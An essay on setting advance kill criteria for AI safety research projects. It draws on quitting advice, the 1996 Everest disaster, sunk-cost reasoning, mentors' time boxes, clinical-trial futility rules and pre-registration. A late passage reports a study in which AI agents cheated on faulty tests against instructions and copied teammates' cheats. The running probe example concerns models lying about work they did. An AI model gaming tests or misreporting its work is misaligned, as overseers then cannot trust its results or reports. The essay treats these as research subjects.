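# Setting kill criteria in advance for empirical AI safety research projects

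## What a kill criterion is

A kill criterion is a condition for abandoning a project, set before the project starts. It usually pairs a result with a date, and the work stops if the result has not appeared by then. Investors, mountaineers and poker players use such rules, and companies use them to decide which new products to drop. In AI safety, several experienced supervisors give similar advice under other names, such as failing fast. Experiments in the field often produce nothing useful, and the people running them tend to notice late.

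Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to detect when the model is lying. After ten weeks, the probe does well on its training examples but little better than chance on new ones. Each week, the researcher has found a sensible reason to continue, such as a bug in the data, another layer of the network to try, or a larger model. But the researcher has never written down what would count as failure, so there has been no obvious time to stop.

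### The four parts

Before starting, the researcher could have written: "I will stop working on probes and start my reserve project unless, by the end of week four, the probe catches at least 70% of lies in scenarios that were not in its training data, while flagging at most 5% of honest answers." The numbers are invented, but any usable kill criterion has the same four parts.

- The result: something a colleague could check without asking the researcher how the work is going. "Promising signs" would not do, because almost any month of experiments produces some.
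- The date: here, the end of week four.
- The action if the result is missing: stopping, and preferably a named thing to do next.
- The scope: how much the researcher gives up. It could be one implementation (this probe, on this layer of this model), one method (probes in general) or the whole question (whether anyone can detect deception from a model's internals).

Scope is easy to leave out of a kill criterion. Without it, a researcher who wants to continue can always say that only this particular layer failed, and one who is fed up may drop a good question because of a single bad run, even though a coding error could explain the result. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, makes a similar distinction in *My Research Process* (2025) between deciding when to move on from an experiment and deciding when to give up on a hypothesis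 and work on something else. Nanda also sorts goals by how long they take: months for the aim of the project, weeks for the current part of it, and days for the immediate objective. The dates in kill criteria can follow the same scale, since a few days may be enough to reject an implementation but are rarely enough to reject a research question.

### Duke's formula and the Everest example

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player with training in cognitive psychology, set out the idea for general readers in *Quit* (2022). Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives Duke's template: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." The best criteria contain both a state and a date, according to the notes for *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*, a Coaching for Leaders podcast interview.

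Some of Duke's examples are looser than that. One is a poker player who leaves the table after losing $2,000, whenever that happens. Another, in Wharton Executive Education's *It’s Not You—It’s Your Goals*, is a salesperson who will pursue a lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room". The poker rule works without a date because a player can see at once that they have lost $2,000. In a failing research project, the main sign of failure is usually a missing result, and without a deadline a researcher can keep expecting that result to appear.

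Duke's main illustration comes from mountaineering. Climbers on Everest set a turnaround time, an hour at which they head down wherever they are, because thin air clouds judgment near the top and descending in the dark is dangerous. On 10 May 1996, three clients of the guide Rob Hall were stuck behind slower climbers. Duke says in Top Traders Unplugged's *Pro Poker Player Annie Duke on When to Quit* that one of them asked Hall how far away the summit was. Hall said about three hours, which would take them well past their 1 p.m. limit. According to the timeline in Mission-Centered Solutions' *Case Study* (2010), they turned round at 11:30 a.m. and were back in camp at about 2 p.m. Once they knew they could not reach the summit by 1 p.m., they had no reason to keep climbing until then.

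Hall went on and helped another client, Doug Hansen, reach the summit at about 4 p.m. That was at least two hours past the limit Hall had otherwise insisted on, according to *Turn Around, Guys!* (Viesturs and Roberts, 2006). Hall and Hansen both died, as did Scott Fischer, who led a second team and had also reached the summit late. The storm killed eight climbers that night, according to *I wish I'd never gone* (Schaffer, 2026).

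Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, explains that the leaders wanted a fixed hour for turning back because they expected climbers close to the summit to give too much weight to the effort they had already made. Nobody then held the leaders to it. Hall had told the clients that he would tolerate no dissent on the mountain, and a guide on Fischer's team kept his doubts to himself. Hall had also suggested either 1 or 2 p.m. without committing to either, according to LitCharts' *Into Thin Air*, a study guide to the book by Jon Krakauer, one of Hall's clients. The three men who turned back had assumed the earlier time.

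The disaster shows how a turnaround time can fail in use, either because the limit is vague or because nobody may contradict the leader. One case cannot show how often turnaround times save lives, and Krakauer survived even though he reached the summit at 1:12 p.m., past the earlier limit. A turnaround time ends only one attempt and leaves the climber free to try again. Hansen had turned back not far below the summit in 1995, and 1996 was his second try.

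People talked about "killing" projects before Duke's book. In the 1980s the business academics Robert Cooper and Scott Edgett developed Stage-Gate, a method that divides product development into stages separated by "gates". Mind Tools' *What Is Stage-Gate® Innovation?* explains that managers called gatekeepers make a "Go/Kill" decision at each gate, and the idea advances only if the evidence justifies it. PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* lists objective "Go/Kill criteria" among the method's features. Duke's phrase may come from Stage-Gate, though similar wording is weak evidence of that. O'Reilly's *To Kill or Not to Kill* reports Cooper's finding that many companies either had no such criteria or failed to act when the data went against a project.

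### Why the ten weeks do not count

In week ten, the researcher would need six more weeks to finish the probe, with a 20% chance of a useful result. Another project would also take six weeks, with a 40% chance. This example assumes that the two results would be equally valuable.

The ten weeks already spent are gone whether the researcher stays or leaves, even though leaving feels like throwing them away. The choice should therefore depend on the next six weeks, which have a 20% chance of producing a result if the researcher stays and a 40% chance if the researcher leaves for the other project. Staying makes sense only if the probe result would be worth more than twice as much as the other one.

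A sunk cost is time or money that no later decision can recover. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer wrote in 1985 that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions", but people in experiments often let sunk costs influence their decisions.

The principle concerns the cost of past work. What the work taught or built is another matter, and can properly change the decision. Take the 20%. Suppose that at the start the researcher thought it equally likely that the method would work or not. Suppose also that a working method would have shown some clear signal within ten weeks three times out of four, and a hopeless one never would. Ten weeks without a signal then bring the chance that the method works down to

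0.5 × 0.25 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.20.

So the past ten weeks matter as evidence, and they count against continuing. A clear signal in week nine would have moved the figure the other way.

Past work can also reduce the work that remains. If the ten weeks had left a clean dataset and working code, finishing might take two weeks instead of six. A 20% chance of success for two weeks' work is ten percentage points a week, compared with less than seven for the rival project. The researcher should then finish the probe first, even though it is still less likely to succeed.

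The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that reacting to past costs is rational in a broad range of situations. They point to reputation and to limits on time and money, as well as to the information that past spending carries. A researcher known for dropping projects, for example, may find it harder to recruit collaborators. Time is short at MATS, a mentoring programme in which new researchers do AI safety projects under established ones. MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 fellowship for ten weeks, and its summer 2027 fellowship runs from 1 June to 20 August. A fellow in week ten of the summer programme has too little time left for a six-week alternative project, and may do best to write up whatever exists.

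The same calculation applies in these cases, because each changes something about the future, whether the odds, the time left, or other people's willingness to help. But an onlooker can't tell that someone is committing a fallacy just because they persist. The calculation should also include what is lost by switching projects. Nanda warns that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly learn nothing, and the six weeks allowed for a new project should include the necessary reading and setup.

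### Neighbouring ideas

A kill criterion is easy to confuse with a time box, which is a period of work that has a length fixed in advance and ends in a decision. "I will give probes four weeks and then see" is a time box, because the researcher has set a date for the decision but no rule for making it. It becomes a kill criterion when the researcher adds the 70% threshold and a commitment to stop below it. Without the threshold, someone who has just spent four weeks on the probe must decide whether 55% is close enough.

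A periodic review is broader than a kill criterion. Wharton Executive Education lists it as a separate step, in which people reassess at set intervals whether the goal still justifies the resources it takes. Nanda recommends a weekly review with prompts about progress, obstacles and mistakes. A review can pick up developments that nobody foresaw, such as another group publishing the same result, whereas a kill criterion covers only the kind of failure its author imagined. The weakness of a review is that the reviewer is usually in the middle of the project and wants it to succeed.

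A pivot is a move from one approach or project to another. Researchers may pivot because their project failed a kill criterion, because something better turned up, or because they changed their minds about what a whole line of work can deliver. Nanda describes a change of that size in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of work that it could test on today's models.

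Discouragement is a poor substitute for any of these. Nanda tells new researchers to expect frustration, dead ends and failed hypotheses, so a bad mood in week five is weak evidence of whether the project will work. Hope is also unreliable, since according to Drake, Duke holds that quitting on time usually feels like quitting too early. A hunch can be worth acting on when it is based on experience. Two days before the Everest disaster, Ed Viesturs and the rest of a film crew abandoned their ascent because, as he told the teams coming up, "It just doesn't feel right." Viesturs had watched the clouds and wind for a week and had long experience of high mountains. Someone on a first research project has much less experience to base a hunch on.

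### Before and after there is a hypothesis

How hard a kill criterion is to write depends on how far the project has got. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, a guide based on supervising more than twenty papers, divides research into four stages:

- Ideation, in which the researcher chooses a problem.
- Exploration, in which the researcher tries things out to learn what the right questions are.
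- Understanding, in which the researcher tests definite hypotheses.
- Distillation, in which the researcher reduces the findings to a few well-supported claims and writes them up.

Projects slide back from later stages to earlier ones, and Nanda regards this as normal.

On this account, the understanding stage begins when researchers can write down a hypothesis and have some idea what evidence would show it to be true or false. This gives them the first part of a kill criterion. One of Nanda's examples is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the special marker that ends the user's turn. If they do, wiping the model's internal activity at that marker should make its replies worse. Before running the test, a researcher can state how much worse they should get, limit the test to a few days, and decide what to drop if the replies hardly change.

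Kill criteria are harder to set for exploratory projects. Nanda's example is a project that starts with the question of what changes inside a language model during chat fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nanda advises researchers at this stage to put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". They don't yet expect a particular result, so they can't name one whose absence should end the project. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and might end the project over a test that had little to do with what was interesting about it.

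People also misjudge which stage they are in. Nanda finds that junior researchers often get stuck early on because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. The researcher with the probe may be one of them, because "a probe can detect deception" doesn't specify whether deception means lying on instruction, hiding a relevant fact or pretending to be less capable. A probe could pass on one of these and fail on another, so the 70% threshold has no clear meaning until the researcher chooses a definition.

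Mentors deal with this stage partly by limiting how long it may last. Nanda also suggests asking which basic assumptions make a topic seem interesting, and looking for the quickest experiment that could overturn them. For the deception project, one such assumption is that the model sometimes gives false answers despite having the information to answer correctly. If those answers are only mistakes, there is no deception to detect. The researcher can therefore set a criterion even at this stage. If two days of reading the model's answers do not turn up twenty clear cases, the researcher drops that set of scenarios before training any probe on it.

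## What AI safety mentors advise, and how to set the rule

Nanda also suggests two days as one of the limits for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In 2025, he advised them to spend a few weeks practising on throwaway projects of one to five days each before attempting full ones.

| Type of project | Warning sign | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|---|
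| Mini-project | Two hours without learning anything | Switch to another approach |
| Mini-project | Two or three approaches have been dead ends | It is fine to pick another problem |
| Full project | More than five hours without learning anything new | Probably try a different approach |
| Full project | More than two days without learning anything new | Seriously consider doing something else |
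| Full project | A sprint of one to two weeks has ended | Pivot unless the project feels truly promising |

The limits in hours and days run from the last time the researcher learned something, so an experiment that fails but rules something out resets them. This suits exploration, but it would not have stopped the researcher with the probe, who may never have gone two days without a small discovery.

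The sprint covers that case because it ends on a fixed date whatever the researcher has learned. It also reverses the usual default, so the researcher needs a reason to continue. Nanda recommends spending an hour or two on a post-mortem before deciding.

These numbers suit fast experiments. Nanda thinks a researcher who is exploring should aim for a new plot every few minutes if the experiments allow it. Someone who waits three days for each training run cannot use a five-hour limit, and would do better to set the limit in experiments instead of hours.

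Nanda also uses time boxes to select his own MATS fellows. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem. About 32 of them enter a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week sprint in pairs. He then takes about eight into a twelve-week research phase, based largely on their sprints. A project can continue even if the applicant isn't selected. In an earlier round, Nanda helped eight to ten people who hadn't reached the research phase write papers based on their sprints.

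### Google DeepMind's two-week time box

In December 2025, Nanda's team published a fuller procedure for exploratory projects. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends these steps:

1. Start somewhere that is likely to produce useful findings, such as deceptive behaviour in models that people already use.
2. Set the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims for a clear signal within two weeks, though the right length depends on the cost of experiments and the number of people.
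3. Follow curiosity during that time, but stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work is going anywhere.
4. At the end, look for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly yet.
5. If no proxy task turns up after a genuine effort, move to another approach or project. Anyone who still wants to continue should set a second time box, and should do so only once.

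The team also recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

Researchers may choose the proxy task after seeing what they have found. In a MATS project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The base model could also backtrack when given the "Wait", so perhaps its only shortcoming was not backtracking at the right times. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If it had done no better than the base model alone, the explanation would have failed.

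None of this advice uses the phrase "kill criteria", and much of it is check-ins. The timer Nanda suggests for every hour or two and the team's pause every few days only prompt researchers to think about whether to continue. The five-hour and two-day limits are a little stronger, but Nanda hedges them with "probably" and "seriously consider".

The end of a sprint or time box comes closer to a binding rule, because the researcher has to make a decision and the default is to leave the project. The strictest part is the limit of one extension, although it too is an unenforced recommendation. The team would relax its rules for researchers with unusually good judgment and early access to new models, but doesn't expect many readers to qualify.

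Even with a sprint or time box, the researcher still decides what counts as "truly promising" or as a sign of life, so neither is a kill criterion.

### Comparing a project with its best alternative

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who mentors MATS fellows, relies less on fixed periods. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes a common trap in which a project progresses too slowly and never produces a clear result. Continuing always seems useful because another week would bring a little more progress. He advises keeping other promising projects in mind and asking whether one of them would make better use of the week.

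He gives an example from his own work. He was paying a company, Surge, to have people write test questions for language models while he spent most of his time on another project. Each round took about a week. One weekend he tried having a language model write the questions instead, and by the end of it he had a large set that worked. His main project had produced some results, but he dropped it because the new one was much more promising.

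Perez doesn't recommend that junior researchers run two projects at once. Keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes so much time that a beginner who works 20 hours a week on a project may achieve almost nothing. Junior researchers can instead talk to colleagues about other ideas and write a two-page plan for the best one. If the idea still looks good, they can pause their current project for a week to test it.

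Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) recommends switching when a project reaches diminishing returns, but sets no date or threshold. Its process gives other people regular chances to notice a problem, because junior collaborators post an update after each full day's work and bring results and proposed next steps to a weekly meeting.

Some decisions about stopping should be made before a project starts. When choosing between ideas, Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, considers how easy each project would be to abandon. Perez is wary of projects that need a month of preparation before the first experiment, because the researcher would spend that month without evidence about whether the idea works. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, but would first look for a simpler experiment.

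MATS teams also vary in how long they explore before settling on projects. In early 2026, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud's team spent about five of its twelve weeks on small experiments, while most teams spent no more than two weeks exploring. A two-week limit would have stopped Turner and Cloud's team less than halfway through its search.

### Which experiment to run first

How quickly a researcher discovers that a project will fail depends partly on the order of the work. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to do the easy parts first, then find that the hard part was impossible and have to throw away most of the earlier work. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

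Steinhardt illustrates this with a project that has two parts, both of which must succeed. The easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard part takes four hours and has a 40% chance. He compares the two possible orders in two ways.

One way is to work out how much time an early failure would save. If the researcher starts with the easy part, there is a 10% chance that it fails and makes the four-hour part unnecessary:

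0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes saved on average.

Starting with the hard part gives a 60% chance of avoiding the 30-minute part:

0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes saved on average.

On this calculation, the easy part should come first.

The other way is to sort the parts by failure rate. Steinhardt assumes that a failure is equally likely to show up in any minute of the work, provided that it has not shown up already. If failures arrive at rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without one is exp(−λt). That chance is also the task's probability of success, p, so

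λ = −ln(p)/t.

The easy part has a failure rate of about 0.21 an hour and the hard part about 0.23, so the hard part should now come first.

The answers differ because they assume the researcher learns about a failure at different times. The time-saved calculation assumes that failure always becomes clear at the end of a task. With a constant failure rate, a hard part that fails does so after about an hour and 40 minutes on average, so trying it first takes less time. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice.

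The order hardly matters in this example. If failures show up only at the end, the project takes an average of 246 minutes with the easy part first and 252 with the hard part first. If they can show up at any time, the averages are about 170 and 169 minutes. Finding failures earlier saves more than an hour in either order.

This supports Steinhardt's further advice to "de-risk" every part of a project before completing any of them, by looking for a quick test of whether each part can work. Before preparing a large dataset, for example, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Perez does the same with language models by trying a few prompts in a chat window before any fine-tuning, and leaving reinforcement learning until last.

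The failure rate is more useful when a project has many parts, because the researcher can sort them by rate instead of comparing every possible order. It also gives a clear order when the parts are very different. Steinhardt compares a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a two-hour task that has a 65% chance. Their failure rates are about 0.009 and 0.22 an hour, and both methods put the two-hour task first. The inputs are guesses, so a small difference such as 0.21 against 0.23 should not decide the order.

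### What a failed experiment rules out

A researcher who finds failures quickly may also give up on good ideas too quickly. Steinhardt warns against concluding that an approach doesn't work because one version of it failed. If a method has three steps that depend on each other, and there are ten ways to do each step, there are 1,000 combinations, and the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of them.

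Steinhardt asks why an experiment failed before trying another version. He once spent months on different approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. He also sets a high standard for ruling an idea out. Losing enthusiasm after a few attempts is not enough, though it is a good reason to look for an argument that the approach cannot work.

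One useful check is to measure a "ceiling", the best performance the method could reach if the researcher cheated. In the deception project, the researcher could train a probe on examples from the same scenarios as the test. If even that probe does badly, the cause is something other than poor generalisation to new scenarios, such as broken code or a model layer that doesn't hold the information in a form a simple probe can use.

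When a method fails, researchers can also try another way to answer the same question. In another MATS project described by Google DeepMind, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all its training data, without changing the data. Several methods failed, and they tried different datasets, but they kept the same goal and eventually succeeded by removing unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training.

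A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* argues that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to show that an abstract idea in deep learning is false, and prefers testing many distinct approaches quickly. If ideas are that hard to disprove, a researcher will often have to stop without knowing whether the approach could have worked, so the date in a kill criterion has to reflect how much time the approach deserves.

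### Calculating a stopping date

A simple model can suggest that date. Suppose that a direction is workable with probability p. If it is workable, success arrives at a constant rate r per week, and if it is not, success never arrives. After t weeks without success, the probability that the direction is workable has fallen to

belief = p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p).

The numerator is the chance that the direction is workable but has not succeeded yet. The denominator adds the chance that it was never workable. The formula uses the same reasoning that lowered the probe's chances from 50% to 20% after ten weeks, but it works for any date.

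Another week is worth its cost as long as

r × belief × value > cost of a week.

Until the project succeeds, the researcher's belief that it can work only falls. Once another week of work is not worth doing, no later week will be either, so the researcher should stop.

Take some illustrative numbers. The researcher gives the direction a 30% chance of being workable and expects success at a rate of 0.5 a week if it is, which means an average wait of two weeks. A success would be worth 20 weeks of ordinary work. The threshold is then

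belief = 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 10%.

Without a success, belief falls from 30% to 21% after one week, 14% after two weeks, and 10% after about 2.7 weeks. A researcher who starts at 50% reaches 10% after about 4.4 weeks.

The value of a week depends on what else the researcher could do with it, so Perez's comparison with other projects matters here. If a reserve project makes each week worth twice as much, the threshold rises to 20%, and a researcher who started with a 30% belief should leave after about 1.1 weeks.

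The success rate, r, affects the stopping date less than one might expect. Starting from the original values, halving or doubling r brings the date forward to a little over two weeks. A lower rate reduces the chance of success each week, and a higher rate makes each week without success stronger evidence that the direction doesn't work.

Stopping on the calculated date will sometimes be a mistake. A researcher who starts with a 30% belief that a direction is workable would stop after 2.7 weeks, abandoning about 26% of workable directions because they had not succeeded yet. Waiting longer would save some of these, but would also mean spending more weeks on directions that never work.

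The model also assumes that success is possible from the first day. If the researcher needs a week to build the dataset, the calculation should start after that week. Since p, r and the value are all guesses, the researcher should treat a result of 2.7 weeks as about three. The researcher should also write the guesses down at the start, because they would be easy to raise later to justify another week.

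### A complete criterion for the deception project

The original criterion required the probe to catch 70% of lies by the end of week four. That date fits the calculation if the researcher spends one week preparing and then three on the probe. The criterion still needs a definition of lying and a simple baseline, because a probe that catches 70% of lies adds little if an easier method catches 75%.

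Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompts and reading the model's written reasoning, so a suitable baseline is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the answer is a lie. This baseline might take a day to set up, with perhaps a 70% chance of leaving room for the probe to improve on it, which gives a failure rate of about 0.36 a day. Spending fifteen working days on a probe with a 30% chance of success gives a rate of only 0.08 a day, so the baseline should come first.

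The team also considers it reasonable to put off work on lie detection until better examples of natural deception exist. That is another reason to begin with the two-day search for clear lies. The full criterion might read as follows, with all the numbers illustrative:

- Question: Can a linear probe detect when this model lies about its own work? An answer counts as a lie if the model says it did something, such as running a test, when the log shows that it did not, and if it tells the truth when asked neutrally. Neither the probe nor the baseline may use the log.
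- End of day two: I will have found at least 20 clear lies by reading the model's answers. If not, I will drop these scenarios before training any probe.
- End of week one: I will have collected 200 lies and 200 honest answers for the test, all from scenarios that I will not use for training, and measured the baseline on them. If the baseline catches more than 85% of the lies while flagging at most 5% of the honest answers, I will stop, because there is too little room for improvement.
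- End of week four: The probe must catch at least 70% of the lies, and at least ten percentage points more than the baseline, while flagging at most 5% of the honest answers.
- Extension: I may have one extra week if I find a specific fault, such as a coding error, that could explain the failure, and if a probe trained on separate examples from the test scenarios catches at least 70% of the lies. A colleague outside the project will check the figures and decide whether the fault qualifies.
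- If the probe fails: I will stop working on linear probes for this model, spend two days writing up the result, and start my reserve project. I may return to the question with a different method, but only as a new project with its own criterion.

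## How this compares with stopping rules and pre-registration

Medical researchers have used stopping rules for decades, and calculate in advance how often each rule will be wrong. The rule most similar to a kill criterion is the futility stop, in which investigators end a trial early because the results so far make success unlikely.

### A futility stop in numbers

Simon (1989), in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, worked out futility stops for small cancer trials. These trials check whether a new drug shrinks tumours often enough to deserve a larger study. The investigators first choose two response rates, one too low to be interesting and one high enough to pursue. For rates of 5% and 25%, one of Simon's designs has three steps:

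1. Treat nine patients. If none of them responds, stop and drop the drug.
2. If at least one responds, treat eight more, which makes 17.
3. Drop the drug if two or fewer of the 17 respond. Otherwise, recommend further study.

If the true response rate is 5%, there is a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that none of the nine patients responds and the trial stops early, so the trial treats 12 patients on average instead of 17. If the true rate is 25%, there is a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) that the investigators drop a good drug after nine patients.

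Any kill criterion can go wrong in the same two ways. A wrong stop abandons a project that would have succeeded, and a wrong continuation carries on with one that will fail. Moving the first check changes how often each happens:

| Stop if nobody responds among the first | Wrong stops (true rate 25%) | Wrong continuations (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 patients | 24% | 23% |
| 9 patients | 7.5% | 37% |
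| 12 patients | 3.2% | 46% |
| 14 patients | 1.8% | 51% |

Waiting longer makes investigators less likely to drop a good drug, but it also gives a poor drug more chances to produce one lucky response. Investigators can reduce both errors by collecting more data and requiring more responses to continue. If they treated 18 patients and stopped when no more than one responded, they would stop 3.9% of good drugs and continue with 23% of poor ones, but they would need twice as many patients as in the nine-patient check.

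The early check does little harm in Simon's design. Over both stages, the investigators drop a drug with a 25% response rate about 19% of the time. If they always treated all 17 patients and kept the same final cut-off, they would still drop it 16% of the time. The difference is small because most trials that start with nine failures would miss the final cut-off anyway.

The share of stops that are mistakes depends on how many ideas are good to begin with. Suppose 20 of 100 drugs have the higher response rate and 80 the lower one. The nine-patient check would stop about 50 of the poor drugs and one or two of the good ones. In a field where most projects fail, a researcher can therefore use a fairly strict criterion without losing many good projects.

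A researcher could treat nine attempts at a method like Simon's nine patients, but only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. Nine training runs that share a coding error provide closer to the evidence of one attempt than of nine. Simon has a similar concern about very mixed groups of patients, because the first few may be unrepresentative, and suggests that a larger first stage may be better for such groups.

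Simon allows only one early check because doctors find it awkward to stop enrolling patients while they wait for results. Even so, two-stage designs often achieve much of the saving that constant checking would bring. For a project lasting a few weeks, one well-timed check may be enough.

### Why stopping on success is different

Simon's design does not allow a trial to stop early for success. When a drug is doing well, investigators usually want more patients so they can measure how well it works and for how long. There is also a statistical reason to be careful about stopping on success.

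Most trials end with a significance test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Investigators usually call a result significant if that figure is below 5%, so a useless treatment passes a single test about 5% of the time. If they test the data repeatedly as patients come in and stop at the first significant result, a useless treatment gets several chances to pass.

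Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. One of their questions was whether the risk becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. It becomes noticeable much sooner:

- With five looks at the data, the false-positive rate is about 14%, according to simulations by Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*.
- With ten looks, it is nearly 20%. McPherson published this figure for doctors in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.
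- With 100 looks, it reached 37.6% in a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026).

Five separate trials of a useless treatment would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at one trial would give a lower chance because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

Investigators can bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5% by making each test stricter. For ten looks, McPherson's threshold was 1.07%. Some methods use the same threshold at every look, and others vary it. Skovlund applied one of each to a completed breast cancer trial of 350 patients, as if the investigators had planned three looks. At the first look, after four years, 22 of the 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of the 126 in the control group, and the p-value was 1.14%. Pocock's method, which uses a threshold of 2.2% at every look, would have ended the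 trial there. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a threshold of 0.06% at the first look, so the trial would have continued until year seven, when the evidence was much stronger.

Futility checks, by contrast, cannot raise the false-positive rate, because they can only stop trials that might otherwise have ended in a false success. In Simon's example, treating all 17 patients every time would pass a drug with a 5% response rate 5.03% of the time, and the early check lowers this to 4.7%. In the simulations in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, allowing only futility stops generally reduced false positives, but it also reduced the chance of detecting a treatment that worked. Careless futility rules can make that loss large. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, such rules kept false positives below 5% but left the chance of finding a real difference far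 below the 80% target.

The deception project has both kinds of rule, because the researcher stops if the probe fails and reports a success if it passes. Stopping early on a bad result would lead the researcher to abandon some good probes, while checking repeatedly for a good result would make a reported success less reliable. For example, a probe that catches 66% of lies on average has about a 13% chance of meeting the 70% threshold by luck, by catching at least 140 of the 200 test lies. A researcher who scores a slightly different version every evening and stops at the first pass has many more chances to get a lucky result.

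The researcher should therefore use separate examples for daily checks and score the probe on the test set once, at the end of week four. The optional fifth week adds a second evaluation, which requires new test examples.

### Binding rules and independent committees

A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. With a binding rule, the investigators must stop when the results cross the futility boundary, and the statistician can assume they will when setting the threshold for success. Simon's design has a binding rule. If the investigators ignored nine failures and treated the other eight patients anyway, the false-positive rate would rise from 4.7% to 5.03%, just above the 5% limit.

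With a non-binding futility rule, the statistician sets the success threshold as if the rule did not exist, so the investigators can continue after the futility threshold is crossed without raising the false-positive rate. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*, the protocol for a malaria trial in Kenya, uses this kind of rule. The investigators look at the data once, after 528 events, which is half the planned information. They may stop if the test gives a figure above 34.5%, but they can continue for other reasons.

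A kill criterion should bind the researcher, since its purpose is to prevent a late change of mind. But ignoring one does not invalidate a later success. If the researcher works on the probe for three more months and it then passes an unchanged test on new examples, the result is as sound as it would have been in week four. The researcher has, however, lost three months that could have gone to another project.

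In large trials, the people running the study often don't make the stopping decision alone. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline on reporting trials, recommends that, ideally, an independent data monitoring committee assess the results as they accumulate. According to Skovlund, these committees exist mainly to protect patients, but they also keep early results from the doctors who enrol patients. Doctors may lose interest if they see little difference between the treatments, and some may refuse to assign treatments at random if they see a promising one. Many trials have ended early because enrolment dried up after the interim results became known.

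Skovlund suggests treating the statistical rules as guidelines, because a committee must also consider side effects and new evidence from elsewhere. That flexibility is safer with a committee than with someone who wants the project to succeed.

An AI safety researcher can copy only part of this arrangement. Someone training a probe has to look at their results every day to find errors, so nobody can hide the results from them. But the colleague who decides on the extra week can also score the final test set, so that the researcher cannot check results on it early.

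### What pre-registration adds

Pre-registration means recording hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data. Without a record, a researcher can choose the most favorable measure or subgroup after seeing the results and present it as the original prediction. The researcher may do this without noticing, because the chosen measure often seems obvious afterwards.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating among AI agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the agents were told not to write code to fit the tests. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

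Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol containing:

- the design and the number of agents
- the main outcome and the comparisons between groups
- the analysis code
- a predicted range for each hypothesis.

Vaid dated and gave the reason for any change made during an experiment. Vaid planned an analysis combining the experiments only after running them, and so treats the preregistered tests as the confirmatory results. One prediction was that agents copied cheats because the system had accepted them. Acceptance did make copying much more common, but most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, so acceptance explains only part of the copying.

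Outsiders cannot yet check when these protocols were written, because Vaid kept them in the project's own repository and plans to release them with the published article. A public registry would have provided an independent date from the start.

Some journals go further with registered reports. They review the question and methods before the researcher collects the data, and agree to publish whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. But psychologists' predictions are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so many failed predictions probably never appear in ordinary papers, or appear there in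 a different form.

Pre-registration helps make a study's claims reliable, but researchers can still spend a year reaching a sound but useless answer. Kill criteria are meant to save that time. A researcher who applies them strictly can move quickly between projects and still publish something false.

Kill criteria can also conflict with pre-registration, because a preregistered experiment normally runs to its planned size even if the early results look hopeless. Vaid used 84 agents per condition in most experiments, and stopping an experiment early would have saved little. For a three-week training run, the researcher could protect both the claim and their time by including a futility check, with its date and threshold, in the pre-registration.

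### Choosing the test after exploring

Nanda recommends an informal version of pre-registration, in which researchers track which results came before they formed a claim and which came after. He finds a prediction more convincing when a planned experiment then confirms it than an explanation of existing results. This seems to conflict with his team's time-box procedure, which lets researchers choose a proxy task after they finish exploring.

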